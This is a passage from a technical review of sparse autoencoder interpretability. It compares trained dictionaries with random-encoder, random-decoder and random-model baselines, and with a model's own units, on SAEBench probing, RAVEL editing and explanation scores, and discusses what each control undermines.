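Besides explanation scores, they used two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for autoencoders. In sparse probing, the experimenter picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on it. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still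 say that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 features active at a time.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 79% | 57% | 48% |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
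| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The average explanation score was 0.90 for fully trained features and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones, with 0.5 again expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match fully trained dictionaries, but they use the highest-scoring baseline for each test. In the table, the frozen decoder comes closest to the fully trained dictionary on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing, but neither comes close on both. Across layers, models and types of autoencoder, the fully trained dictionary scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

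### How random the baselines are

The close match in explanation scores comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which can learn a good deal. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $\mathbf{r}$ has the form

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, $\mathbf{r}$ is nearly perpendicular to any given concept's direction. Training can therefore give the feature a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of a given concept direction falling within the range that any of the decoder directions can reach. That rules out a close match, but it leaves room for a partial one.

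The soft-frozen decoder is paired with a fully trainable encoder, and explanation scores depend on the encoder. A score of 0.88 therefore shows that a feature can respond to describable text even when its decoder direction is mostly random, but not that a random encoder would score as well.

The frozen encoder tests that directly, and its explanations are clearly worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Still, one of its explanations, "terms related to measurements and quantities", would sound convincing in any list of features. With a high enough threshold, a random direction is active only on the states furthest along it, and those may well come from similar text. Presenting a few well-explained features out of thousands therefore shows very little.

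Probing has a similar weakness. The experimenter chooses the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and some random directions will line up with the concept by chance. The dictionary with a frozen random encoder scored 0.14 above guessing and the fully trained dictionary scored 0.22, so the random encoder was enough to get about 60% of the gain. Single-feature probing is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned a feature for the concept.

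Editing scores should be compared with about 0.5 rather than zero, because an edit that changes nothing leaves every other fact intact and can score that much. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could match them with hardly any successful editing. In layer 12 of Gemma, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.22 above 0.5, compared with 0.14 for the frozen encoder and 0.05 for the frozen decoder.

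The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained dictionary in layer 12. When the researchers raised the required cosine to 0.95, which shortens the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68. One reason may be that the procedure trains a mask to select which features to swap, and the mask can select many at once. Together, these features can encode the difference between Paris and Tokyo even if no single feature represents a country.

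TopK did well in the synthetic test but showed no advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its earlier advantage was an artefact of the synthetic data. But if these benchmarks can't show whether a dictionary has found the right features, they couldn't have revealed a real advantage either.

The benchmarks are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the SAEBench measures, partly by rerunning them on the same dictionary with new random seeds. Two of them, including one called spurious correlation removal, did so badly that he recommends against using them. The others were noisier and worse at telling dictionaries apart than researchers had assumed. If a trained dictionary scores only slightly better than a random one, the test may therefore be insensitive, or the trained dictionary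 may have learned little.

### The model's own units as a baseline

Training an autoencoder takes effort, so one can also test whether its features are easier to interpret than the model's existing units. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) treated each unit of a feedforward block as a feature. The unit's input weights, or key, determine how active it is, much like an encoder direction. Its output weights, or value, are the vector it adds to the block's output, like a decoder direction.

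They compared these units with public dictionaries for the same blocks, and with the units of a model with random weights. They also tried keeping only the ten most active units on each token. The table shows results for middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Explanation, Gemma | Explanation, Llama | Probing, Gemma | Probing, Llama | Variance explained, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
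| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 70% |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | – | 0.85 | – | 64% |
| Model's own units | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Ten most active units | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 16% |
| Units of a random model | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 100% |

The model's own units had lower explanation scores than the autoencoder's features, but keeping only the ten most active units removed most of the difference. Much of the autoencoder's advantage on this test may therefore come from ignoring weak activations. However, those ten units explain only 16% of the variance. Probing scores differed little between the sets of units and features, and for both models, the random model's units scored higher than the ten most active trained units.

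One of the researchers also judged 50 of the autoencoder's features, 50 of the model's own units and 50 of the transcoder's features from the ten texts that activated each most strongly, without knowing where each came from. The researcher found a recognisable pattern in 15 of the autoencoder's features, 14 of the model's units and 27 of the transcoder's features. The pattern was conceptual, rather than just a word or a punctuation mark, in 9 of those 15, 8 of the 14 and 11 of the 27.

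This looks very different from Jermyn's blind ratings, in which features scored far above neurons. The language models, rubrics and raters were different, and Jermyn sampled from the whole activation range, not just the strongest examples. With 50 items per group, a true difference of 15 percentage points in the share of conceptual features could easily have gone unnoticed. The new ratings show that an advantage over neurons in a one-layer model may not carry over to a larger one, but they don't overturn the earlier ratings.

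Ye and colleagues also found that 66% of the transcoder's features had no counterpart among the model's units with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They suggest that the transcoder may have split the units' content into simpler parts or learned features that the model lacks. Superposition would produce the same result, because a feature spread evenly over 16 units with perpendicular output vectors has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each of them.

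### Which tests each control undermines

The controls randomise different things, so each bears on different tests.

| Control | What it undermines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random language model | Average explanation scores and reconstruction as signs of learned computation | Explanations of features active on varied tokens; effects on the output |
| Random decoder directions | Good explanations as evidence about the decoder; single-feature probing | Logit weights; ablation or steering of single features |
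| Random encoder directions | Single-feature probing; a few well-explained examples as evidence about a whole dictionary | Average explanation scores, which fall |
| Model's own units | The claim that autoencoder features are much easier to explain than neurons | Whether either set of scores reflects learning |

The main defense of output tests comes from Bricken and colleagues, who argue that a feature's downstream effects are independent evidence because the autoencoder's training didn't use them. None of these controls contradicts that argument for single features, but the editing results show that a largely random dictionary can pass a test of downstream effects when the procedure is allowed to change many features together.

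The reply also needs a qualification for models with tied embeddings, which use the same vector for a token at input and output. Even in an untrained model with tied embeddings, a feature that only records "small" would seem to promote that token. In 768 dimensions, a random vector's dot product with itself is about 28 times as large as its typical dot product with another random vector of the same length. Agreement between input and output is better evidence when the promoted tokens differ from the activating ones, as with the feature that is active on "pone" and predicts a full stop.

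Random decoder directions drawn from different seeds would almost never match, so a counterpart in another dictionary at a cosine of 0.7 rules out that kind of randomness. The test is much weaker when the dictionaries share a seed, because two soft-frozen directions with the same starting value would have a cosine of about 0.64 even if everything they had learned was unrelated. Matching also can't show whether a feature comes from the model or from the text, since two random language models run on the same corpus could both yield a feature for "small".
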